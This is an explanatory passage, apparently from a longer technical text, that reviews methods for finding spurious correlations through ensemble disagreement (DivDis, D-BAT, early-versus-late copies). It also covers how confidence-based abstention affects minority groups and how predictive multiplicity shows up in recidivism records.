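If separate runs don't produce different rules, training can ask for them directly. DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", is the method of Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, so that all heads compute their answers from the same internal features. Besides the labelled training data, it needs a set of unlabelled inputs, the target set, in which the spurious feature doesn't always match the label. Training and selection go as follows:

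1. Train every head to predict the labels of the training data.
2. At the same time, penalise every pair of heads for giving statistically dependent answers on the target set.
3. Rank the target inputs by how far apart the heads' answers are, and have a person label the few at the top (16 in most experiments).
4. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

The first two steps minimise a single objective:

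Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_xent is the usual prediction loss of head fᵢ on the labelled data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target set, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. L_reg keeps each head's mix of predicted labels on the target set close to an expected mix, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

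If heads are rewarded directly for disagreeing, one head can always give the opposite answer to another while relying on the same feature. A mutual information penalty is equally large for an exact opposite and an exact copy. The table shows this for two equally common classes, with values calculated for this illustration in natural-log units.

| Pair of heads | Disputed share of the target set | Heads differ on | Mutual information |
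|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one rule | any | 0% | 0.69 |
| One rule and its opposite | any | 100% | 0.69 |
| Bird rule and background rule | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Bird rule and background rule | 5% | 5% | 0.49 |
| Bird rule and background rule | none | 0% | 0.69 |

L_reg prevents a head from answering "landbird" to every target picture. The penalty alone would allow this, because such a head has zero mutual information with any other head.

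### From 36% to 82% on Waterbirds

For the main test, Lee and colleagues removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training data, so that the background predicted every label. They used the original validation images, without their labels, as the target set.

A plain ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned a good rule about birds. DivDis, with two heads and the same kind of selection, reached 82.4%, or 77.5% without L_reg.

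Methods designed for data with rare exceptions also failed. *Just Train Twice* scored 26.5%, and Sagawa and colleagues' method, which minimises the loss on the worst group, scored 47.1%. Random guessing would score 50%. A single ordinary network scored 7.0%, compared with the ensemble's 34.8%. Averaging two similar networks wouldn't normally produce such a large difference, so the training settings probably differed. This doesn't affect the comparison with DivDis, which scored far above both.

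Results on faces were less even. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes each. Lee and colleagues chose four pairs of attributes and removed the exceptions, so that one attribute always predicted the other in training. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Attribute to predict | Spurious attribute | Ordinary network | Worst-group loss method | DivDis |
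|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis did worse than an ordinary network on wavy hair. The ordinary network already reached 71.9%, so the intended feature may have been easy enough to learn without help. The standard CelebA task is to recognise blond hair when few blond people in the data are men, so the training data do contain exceptions to the spurious correlation. DivDis reached 55.0% on this task, against 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*, which used group labels to choose its training settings. When the settings for both methods were chosen by average accuracy alone, DivDis still reached 55.0%, but *Just Train Twice* fell to 40.6%.

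Another test used pictures that joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, and the intended answer depended on the vehicle. On new pictures that paired digits and vehicles freely, ordinary training and two methods built for rare exceptions did no better than guessing, while DivDis was more than 75% accurate. Picking the right head took only one label if it came from a picture on which the heads differed strongly, but about 32 labels if the pictures were chosen at random.

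Lee and colleagues also tried selecting a head without any new labels. They made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head, and found that one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph. A person who sees the maps can say which head uses the intended feature. This partly provides the grouping of hypotheses by idea that KWIK learning lacks, because choosing between the two heads is already choosing between two ideas.

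The number of heads has to suit the number of predictive features, however. When each picture combined four small images that all predicted the label, two heads did worse than four. Even with four, the best head for the hardest feature, a CIFAR photograph, reached only 53.4%, barely above guessing and well below the upper bound of 68.7%. If the photograph had been the intended feature, no head would have represented it, and the heads' agreement would have meant little. The gain was also small for a spurious feature that nobody had planted, the drain used to treat a collapsed lung, which reveals the diagnosis in chest X-rays. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC (the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one) from 0.717 to 0.737.

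These figures all measure the accuracy of the head chosen with a person's help. They don't measure how many errors a system would avoid by keeping both heads and abstaining wherever they disagree. On Waterbirds, two good heads would disagree on about half of the test pictures.

### The disputed inputs have to be in the unlabelled data

DivDis can only separate rules that differ on the target set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the Waterbirds validation set by group. In 599 of the set's 1,199 pictures, the bird appears on the background that usually goes with the other kind of bird, such as a gull in a forest or a sparrow on a lake. DivDis thus had hundreds of these pictures to work with, although it had labels for at most a handful.

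Unlabelled pictures are much cheaper than labelled ones, and a system in use collects them anyway. But a log of ordinary inputs contains disputed inputs only as often as they occur in use. In the earlier table, when 5% of the target set is disputed, the bird and background rules have a penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two copies of the same rule. The penalty then favours this pair only weakly, and flexible heads may differ in some other way unrelated to birds. With no disputed inputs, the bird and background rules have the same penalty as two copies. So DivDis is least useful against a combination that first appears after training, unless engineers keep collecting unlabelled inputs and retrain.

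D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) present in *Agree to Disagree*, also requires such a set. It starts from a first network h₁ that somebody has trained in the ordinary way. It then trains a second network h₂ on the sum

L(h₂, x, y) + α · A(h₁, h₂, x̃)

where L is the usual loss on a labelled example (x, y), A penalises h₂ for agreeing with h₁ on an unlabelled input x̃, and α sets the weight of the penalty. An exact opposite would satisfy A best, which is the solution that mutual information avoids. D-BAT relies on the labelled examples to prevent it, since h₂ must still agree with the labels there. It also trains whole networks, one after another in the two-class case, whereas DivDis adds heads to one network.

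LaBonte and colleagues note that both methods suit training data that contain no exceptions, and that they do worse than other methods when the data contain some. The CelebA results for blond hair fit this. When the training data contain exceptions, their labels already contradict the pure background rule, so a method gains little by devoting one of its heads to that rule.

More recent work replaces the target set with artificial inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains spiking networks, whose units exchange discrete pulses, on satellite and aerial images, each blurred with 30% probability. The objective rewards the heads for predicting the right label on sharp images and for differing on blurred ones. This removes the need to collect a separate target set, but the heads learn to differ on inputs that look degraded. A sharp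 picture of a gull in a forest resembles the images on which they learned to agree, so the ensemble works more like a test for novel-looking inputs.

### An early and a late copy of the same network

LaBonte and colleagues found a way to get disagreement without training a second network. They keep a copy of the network from early in training and compare its predictions with those of the fully trained network on held-out examples. A person labels only the examples on which the two disagree, and the researchers use these to adjust the fully trained network's last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute. They expect this to be enough because a network that relies on the background often still computes features of the bird but gives them too little weight.

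Finding a disagreement between two copies requires no labels, unlike finding the errors that *Just Train Twice* relies on, so the same comparison could also be run on new inputs. The best version used less than 3% of the held-out labels, in some cases as few as 20, plus a small set with group labels to choose the training settings. These are worst-group accuracies on two image datasets and two text datasets. The task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide how the meanings of two sentences relate.

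| Dataset | Ordinary training, classes balanced | Last layer retrained, no disagreement used | Last layer adjusted on disagreements | Last layer retrained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 73.7% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds row gives little evidence about whether selecting by disagreement helps, because half of the held-out pictures come from minority groups and retraining on them works without any selection. CelebA is a better test because its held-out data are about as unbalanced as its training data, and selection by disagreement added ten points there. It made no clear difference on CivilComments.

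LaBonte and colleagues report experimental and theoretical evidence that the examples on which networks disagree come from the worst group more often than chance would predict. A toy model, simpler than their analysis, shows one way this can happen. The core and spurious features are each +1 or −1, and a network's score is a · core + b · spurious, with a and b positive. The sign of the score is the network's answer. On majority inputs the two features are equal, so every such network is right. On minority inputs they are opposite, and a network is right only if a is greater than b. Two networks can therefore disagree only on minority inputs, and only if one gives more weight to the core feature and the other to the spurious one.

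This also explains why an early copy can help more than a second random start. Runs from different random starts usually learn the features in the same order and end up relying on them to similar degrees, whereas an early copy has learned mostly the background and the late copy has also learned something about the bird. But if the late copy still relies more on the background, both copies classify the gull in the forest as a landbird, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

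### Colour shortcuts and the digit zero

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, asked the question the other way round, and tested whether a spurious feature makes ordinary ensembles disagree more. They measured disagreement with a standard formula:

disagreement = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. With three classes and three members, disagreement is highest when each member is certain of a different class. If each member gives every class a probability of one third, disagreement is zero, although no member has any idea of the answer. Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, by this disagreement. They attribute the remaining uncertainty, called aleatoric, to chance in the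 answers themselves.

Wimmer and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. They planted one of two spurious features in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. One feature coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its class, and the other coloured only a single pixel in the corner. They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured zeros, which were not in the training data.

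With strong colour shortcuts, the members were each almost certain but contradicted each other on most of the zeros, so disagreement was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, both kinds of uncertainty varied widely from image to image, and few zeros caused full disagreement. The single pixel had an effect similar to that of full colour, but weaker. When the pixel was present in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training, so the measured disagreement depended on when training stopped.

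The zeros in the colour experiment belong to none of the three classes, so a novelty test might catch them and no answer would have been right. The result is therefore weaker evidence that disagreement reveals shortcuts than it first appears. Wimmer and colleagues also tested uncoloured digits from the training classes. The members disagreed less on these. When every training image had been coloured, disagreement was still high among the least confident predictions, and accuracy was 41%, compared with 97% without a shortcut and 33% for guessing.

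Even those digits differ from a gull in a forest, because nothing in an uncoloured image triggers the colour rule, whereas the forest does trigger the background rule. Each network that relies on colour therefore has to extrapolate on the uncoloured digits, and their predictions vary widely. A red 5 would be a closer equivalent, and three networks that had learned "red means 1–3" would probably all give the same wrong answer with confidence. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that networks may all adopt the same shortcut and show no conflict. The experiment shows that networks can disagree sharply when a spurious feature is missing, but not that they disagree when it is present and misleading.

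### Disagreement as a product of the training procedure

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that an ensemble's disagreement reflects how its members were trained and has no fixed relation to what the data leave undetermined. He proves this for two opposite cases.

In the first, inputs are either 0 or 1. At input 0, labels are coin tosses. At input 1, a hidden bit J determines the label, with a 10% chance of error. All training examples are at input 0, so they give no information about J, and the uncertainty about the label at input 1 that is due to J stays at 0.368 nats however many examples there are. A few labels at input 1 would be almost enough to determine J.

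Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many versions of this problem, with J drawn afresh for each. The best single prediction at input 1 is then a 50% chance that the label is 1, and longer training brings every member closer to it. As a result, disagreement, measured by the formula Wimmer and colleagues used, fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The predictions would also pass every calibration test, since the label is 1 in half of the cases.

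Two safeguards make the example less alarming for conflict inputs. A system that uses the members' confidence and ignores their disagreement would get 50% and could abstain. Input 1 also never occurs in the training data, so a novelty test would flag it. Young also covers the case where input 1 is rare. If one training example in a million is at input 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains until about 780,000 training examples. That is the same scale as the earlier 3/n limit for a group that a sample may have missed.

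His second situation is closer to an ordinary ensemble, whose members all fit one fixed set of examples exactly. For a linear model with more weights than examples, he derives how much the members' predictions vary at a new input x:

variance = α² ‖P x‖²

P x is the part of x in directions along which the training inputs don't vary, and α is the size of the random starting weights. An engineer chooses α to make training run well, but doubling it quadruples the variance even though the data are unchanged. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

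The following example, calculated for illustration, applies the formula to a conflict input. Suppose every training picture of a waterbird has a core value of 1, a background value of 3 and the label +1, and every picture of a landbird has the opposite values and the label −1. The background is three times as strong as the bird, and the two always agree. Every member fits these data perfectly. For a waterbird on land, with a core value of 1 and a background value of −3, the members' average prediction is −0.8, which means "landbird", with a standard deviation of 1.9α.

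| Size of starting weights α | Standard deviation of the predictions | Members that answer "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | about 1 in 80,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 34% |

With α = 0.1, an ensemble of any practical size would agree on the wrong answer. With α = 1, an ensemble of five would usually split and the system would abstain. The training data, the two candidate rules and the picture are the same in both cases. Deep networks are not linear, so these numbers don't apply to them, but whether they disagree may well depend on a training setting too.

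Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They divide a model's expected error into label noise, variance and bias. Variance is the amount by which predictions change from one training run to another, and it comes from the random elements of training and from the particular sample of data. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Members of a standard ensemble share one dataset and differ only in the random elements of training, so their disagreement measures the variance from that randomness but not the variance from data sampling or the bias.

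They demonstrated this with a curve that oscillates quickly on the left and is smooth on the right. A standard ensemble of 10 networks showed less variation than 200 networks trained on 20 separate datasets, 10 on each. On the left, regularisation (a restraint on how closely a network may follow the data) kept the ensemble members from learning the oscillations, so they were all wrong in the same way and hardly disagreed. The ensemble's estimate of label noise included these errors instead.

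A shared preference for the background is bias in this sense, because every member errs in the same direction on gulls in forests. Training each member on a different sample from the same source would not remove it, because the background would predict the label equally well in every sample. Jiménez and colleagues found that ensembles trained on resampled data still understate the variance.

They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. This is sensible when members share a mistake, but Young's formula shows that disagreement isn't a reliable lower bound either. Someone who knows the true rule has no uncertainty about it, yet with α = 1 about a third of the members in the two-feature example still contradict the others. A system that abstains when members disagree would lose only coverage in that case, but with α = 0.1 it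 would answer wrongly.

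## Abstaining on low confidence: what happens to minority groups

A single network also gives a sign of doubt, without any second model to compare it with. Along with each answer it outputs a probability for that answer, and the system can abstain when this probability is low. This is the everyday form of selective classification, and it lacks the zero-error guarantee of the perfect form. It works in three steps:

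1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each new input x, compute the classifier's answer and a confidence c(x) in that answer.
3. Answer if c(x) is at least some threshold τ, and abstain otherwise.

Raising τ lowers coverage. An engineer can try many thresholds and plot accuracy on the answered inputs against coverage. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 pictures, 70 of them among the 200 pictures with the lowest confidence. Abstaining on those 200 lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so recalibration that rescales every confidence in the same way can't improve it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) counts ranking error as a separate component of a selective classifier's shortfall.

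A novelty test measures how unusual an input is, while confidence measures how clearly the input falls on one side of the rule the network happened to learn. If a network learned to detect tanks by brightness, a dark picture of a wood is a clear case of "no tank", even if it contains a tank. Unlike disagreement between models, a single network's confidence can reveal a rival rule only if that network has partly learned both. A network that relies partly on the bird and partly on the background may be less sure about a gull in a forest, because the two suggest different answers.

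Models often disagree where their confidence is low. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports that models of nearly equal accuracy agreed almost completely where average confidence exceeded 0.90, but had disagreement rates of 50% to 80% near the decision threshold. When all the models share a shortcut, they can make errors without showing either low confidence or disagreement.

### Five datasets with hidden groups

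In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how abstention affects minority groups. They trained standard networks on five datasets with known spurious features and defined a group for each combination of label and spurious feature. They used the group labels only for evaluation.

| Dataset | Task | Smallest group | Share of training data | Worst-group accuracy as coverage fell |
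|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Blond men | 0.9% | fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Patients with fluid but no support device | 4.9% | mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | 0.9% | mixed |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Entailment with negation words | 0.7% | rose slowly |

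The main confidence measure, softmax response, rescales the network's probability p for its chosen answer. With two classes, the confidence is ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 50% and 1 at p = 88%. The second measure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network ten times with random units switched off and gives higher confidence when the ten probabilities vary less. Both measures showed the same pattern, and dropout did slightly worse.

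Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more. On CelebA, however, worst-group accuracy fell, because more confident answers within that group were more likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, as average coverage fell to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The worst group's error rate therefore went from 1.5 times the next-worst group's to five times.

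Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference to judge whether abstention affected groups evenly. At each threshold, they counted the right and wrong answers the real classifier still gave, then drew the same number of each at random from its answers at full coverage. The reference therefore has the same average accuracy and coverage as the real classifier, but all groups keep the same fraction of their right answers and the same fraction of their wrong ones. It can't be deployed because it requires the true labels. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

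### Confident errors and the margin distribution

The explanation lies in the distribution of the margin, which is c(x) when the answer is right and −c(x) when it is wrong. A large negative margin is a confident error. At threshold τ, the system gives right answers on margins of at least τ, gives wrong answers on margins of at most −τ, and abstains in between. Accuracy on the answered inputs is therefore

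A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Jones and colleagues prove a theorem for margins whose distribution is symmetric about its mean and whose cumulative distribution function has a concave logarithm to the left of the mean. Both conditions hold for a normal distribution and for an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance. Under these conditions, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never increases it if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%.

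Suppose the margins are normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1. Among answers given with confidence m, the odds of being right are then e^(2μm) to 1. If μ = −0.5, an answer has a 50% chance of being right at confidence 0, 27% at confidence 1 and 12% at confidence 2. At confidence 1, the network's predicted probability that its answer is right is 88%.

In the next table, calculated for this illustration, 5% of the 10,000 inputs come from a minority group with μ = −0.5 and the rest come from a majority group with μ = 2.

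| | Majority | Minority | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 97.7% | 31% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy at threshold 1 | 99.8% | 18% | 98.0% |
| Coverage at threshold 1 | 84% | 38% | 82% |
| Errors at full coverage | 216 | 346 | 562 |
| Errors at threshold 1 | 13 | 154 | 167 |

The last column shows that abstention removes 70% of the errors, but not that the minority's share of the errors rises from 62% to 92%. Overall, the classifier keeps 85% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If it kept the same proportions for the minority, as in the group-agnostic reference, its accuracy on that group would be 56% instead of 18%.

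The minority still gets fewer wrong answers than before, 154 instead of 346. Raising the threshold only withdraws answers, so it can't add errors. Accuracy on the minority's remaining answers falls because the system withdraws a larger share of the minority's right answers than of its wrong ones. If abstaining is safe and only the number of errors matters, the threshold is still an improvement, though a much smaller one for the minority than on average. The drop in accuracy matters to anyone who trusts an answer more because the system didn't abstain.

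The theorem doesn't cover every case. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, worst-group accuracy was above 50% at full coverage, but the margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors. Worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as coverage shrank. Jones and colleagues leave open what causes such reversals in general.

Even a group with more than 50% accuracy usually gains less than the reference would give it. If both groups are above 50%, matching the reference at every threshold requires

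f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error_others / error_worst,

where f(0) is the density of a group's margins at zero, and the errors are those at full coverage. If the worst group errs on 40% of its inputs and the others on 5%, the worst group needs at least eight times the others' density of undecided predictions. In simulations with normal margins, this condition rarely held. Jones and colleagues also prove that if the two margin distributions are log-concave (as normal ones are) and differ only by a shift, the worst group never does better than under the reference. The CheXpert-device margins came close to this case.

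### Equal accuracy first

This analysis suggests making accuracy more equal across groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did so with group DRO, the worst-group loss method described earlier. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO targets accuracy only at full coverage, but it also made the margin distributions of the worst group and the average much more alike. Equal accuracy at full coverage does not ensure this, because one group can still have many more confident errors than another.

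The exceptions were two MultiNLI groups, where accuracy dropped once the network was answering less than 1% of their inputs. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 examples from these groups on which the network was most confident and found that 17 had the wrong label, so the drop is weak evidence that the network did worse.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it can't help with a combination that never occurred in training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network that, after ordinary training without group DRO, had nearly perfect accuracy on the majority groups and almost none on the minority groups. If the margins are roughly symmetric, a confidence threshold would lower accuracy on those minority groups even further.

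One could instead train the system to abstain. For language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of this training comes largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to abstain. Earlier work found the same for classifiers. These findings fit Jones and colleagues' advice to improve the classifier first, although they don't concern minority groups.

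### Large pretrained image models

The 2020 experiments fitted each network to the dataset that contained the spurious feature. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three pretrained models without further training. Two are versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and the third is SigLIP, a similar model. Each classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions. The plain version of these descriptions used "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The stronger version used the names of 200 bird species and combined their scores into the same two classes.

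Their confidence score is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, which for two classes ranks pictures exactly as softmax response does. These are the error rates on answered pictures from Waterbirds, at three target coverages:

| Model | Descriptions | Worst-group error at 90%, 80% and 70% coverage | Overall error at the same coverages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | plain | 57.2%, 58.9%, 60.8% | 27.9%, 26.0%, 24.6% |
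| LAION CLIP | plain | 73.0%, 76.7%, 78.6% | 37.2%, 36.2%, 34.7% |
| SigLIP | plain | 51.2%, 52.3%, 52.7% | 14.6%, 12.2%, 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP | species | 30.6%, 28.1%, 24.0% | 12.6%, 9.8%, 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP | species | 30.0%, 25.7%, 21.4% | 10.0%, 7.3%, 5.0% |
| SigLIP | species | 6.7%, 5.3%, 3.5% | 2.8%, 1.5%, 0.7% |

With plain descriptions, more abstention raised the worst group's error rate in all three models, while the overall rate fell. With species names, both rates fell. This pattern matches the 2020 theorem, since worst-group error is above 50% in the first three rows and below 50% in the others. The changes for SigLIP with plain descriptions are too small to be strong evidence.

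The comparison with the group-agnostic reference also mostly held up, with worst-group error clearly above the reference in five of the six cases. For OpenAI CLIP with species names at 80% coverage, worst-group error was 28.1%, against 22.7% for the reference. But the finding did not carry over to NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. No model's worst-context error was clearly above the reference there, and abstention greatly reduced error in the worst context. For SigLIP, that error fell from 6.6% at 90% coverage to 1.4% at 70%. So the harm depends on the dataset and on how badly the model does on the group to begin with.

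Sahoo and colleagues also measured how unevenly the models abstained. With species names and a target coverage of 80%, LAION CLIP answered 82% of all pictures but only 60% of those in the least-answered group. To test whether the background was responsible, they pasted the same birds onto new scenes. For the two CLIP models, switching between land and water changed the lead about 1.6 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. Confidence has an advantage over a density test here because it often drops when the bird and the background conflict, even though both are familiar.

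Measuring confidence by the winning class's raw score alone, ignoring the runner-up, makes coverage more even but raises error. On Waterbirds, it narrowed the coverage gap from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, while overall error rose by about 2 points. On NICO++, it raised the worst context's error by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, it did no better than adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out coverage by making abstention less informative.

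A larger model doesn't reliably narrow the coverage gap either. With OpenAI CLIP, a larger model raised accuracy with species names from 84.5% to 95.0% but widened the gap from 13 to 32 points. With LAION CLIP, a larger model narrowed the gap from 22 to 9 points.

### Language models and a separate threshold for each group

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied three small language models on multiple-choice science questions. For each model, they used labelled questions to set a threshold for answering, meant to keep the error rate on answered questions below 10% with 95% confidence. When the share of hard questions changed, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials. It also exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials when the share stayed the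 same, which they attribute to the small number of labelled questions.

Using separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, with the overall threshold as a fallback, removed the violations for two of the models in 500 trials. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a harder set of questions, the method abstained on everything except with Llama, where it still slightly exceeded the limit in the worst group.

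This remedy wouldn't necessarily protect a group defined by a spurious feature. The main experiments sorted questions by the model's own uncertainty, so a question the model gets wrong with confidence counts as easy. Most of the easy questions are answered correctly, which keeps their overall error rate low. Salem and colleagues repeated the test in which the mix of questions changes, this time using a second model to measure difficulty, and the single threshold still failed. But a second model that relied on the same shortcut would also rate such a question as easy.

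Even if the right groups are known, each one needs enough labelled examples to check its error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10% takes 29 answered examples, even if the model gets all of them right. For a group as rare as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data, finding 29 examples takes about 2,500 ordinary labelled pictures, and more if the guarantee has to hold for several groups at once.

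Confidence can also stop being informative. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models that take several kinds of input by corrupting some of those inputs. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. A confidence threshold can still work when confidence is inflated, as long as right answers rank above wrong ones. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, six of eight had confidence at or near 100% at every level of corruption, leaving little difference in confidence by which to rank their answers.

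### Other grounds for abstaining

One alternative is to check a confident answer against similar cases. The classifier in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) first uses patterns from labelled data to check whether a person appears to belong to a subgroup at risk of discrimination. If so, it compares its prediction with the labels of similar people and can reject a prediction that looks unfair, even when confidence is high. This could catch some confident errors that a threshold misses, provided the data contain the subgroup and the features reveal it.

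*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes dropping confidence as the criterion for abstaining, so that small subgroups don't lose answers merely because they are small. Its classifier abstains only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible fixed answers for a subgroup. This suits a subgroup whose members have mixed labels, but it is the wrong test for a conflict input, because the data reject neither answer and the classifier would give one.

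*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) models a system that hides its prediction from the human decision-maker when uncertainty is high, so the human decides unaided. If uncertain cases are concentrated in under-represented groups, members of those groups get unaided decisions more often. Whether they are better off depends on the human's accuracy on those cases, which the third premise of abstention-only safety assumes.

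## What real records show: conflicting predictions and hidden subgroups

In most of the tests so far, researchers knew the spurious feature because they had planted or labelled it. Records about prisoners, patients and job applicants rarely come with such labels, so researchers cannot compute worst-group accuracy on them directly. They can still train many models of nearly equal accuracy and count the people on whom the models disagree. They can also study a model's errors and look for a feature that explains them. The counts show that conflicting predictions are common in some real records, but they give little information about the cause, which largely determines whether abstaining would help.

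### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly the same accuracy give different predictions for the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measure it against a baseline model, usually the most accurate one available. They fix a tolerance ε and consider every model in some class whose accuracy is at most ε lower, which is the Rashomon set. They then compute two numbers:

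- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction any single model in the set would change.

In this made-up example, three models predict whether ten people will reoffend after leaving prison. Models A and B are each right about eight people, and model C is right about seven.

| Person | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
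|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | reoffended | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | reoffended | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | reoffended | no | no | yes |
| 5 | did not reoffend | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | did not reoffend | no | yes | no |
| 7 | did not reoffend | no | no | yes |
| 8, 9 and 10 | did not reoffend | no | no | no |

A is the baseline. With a tolerance of zero, only B is accurate enough to count as a competitor. It changes the predictions for persons 5 and 6, so ambiguity and discrepancy are both 20%. With a tolerance of 0.1, C also counts, and it changes the predictions for persons 3, 4 and 7. Ambiguity is now 50%, because B and C together affect five people, while discrepancy is 30%. Ambiguity can exceed discrepancy for the same reason that total disagreement can greatly exceed pairwise disagreement in learning theory. A wider tolerance can raise either measure but never lower it.

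Ambiguity counts a person as disputed even if only one model in a million predicts differently from the rest. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models in the minority. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Persons 3 to 7 in the table each have a conflict ratio of one third, so an engineer who counts only people with a ratio above 0.4 would find nobody in this table.

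Yes-or-no predictions can also hide a conflict. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone in the data, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. An authority that intervened at a risk of 30% would treat that person differently depending on the model. Conversely, estimates of 49% and 51% count as a conflict when the cutoff is 50%, although they mean nearly the same. The paper proposes letting users choose how far apart two risk estimates must be before they count as conflicting.

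### Recidivism records from two countries

Much of this work concerns recidivism, the return to crime after release. The usual data set is COMPAS, a set of US records named after a risk-assessment tool. Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied it in 2020 and found substantial conflict between the predictions of similarly accurate models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues used a version of COMPAS with 6,907 people and 12 features to predict whether each person would reoffend within two years. They used small decision trees, for which an existing algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set. With a tolerance of 0.05, the set contained more than two million trees. For 52% of people, at least two of these trees gave different predictions.

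For most kinds of model, nobody can make such a list, so Frohnapfel and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute. They trained models with varied settings on varied samples of the data and kept the accurate ones. Just 500 trees obtained this way disagreed on 48% of people, which is about nine-tenths of the conflict found with the complete list. This is encouraging for decision trees, but the same check isn't possible for large neural networks because there is no complete list to compare with.

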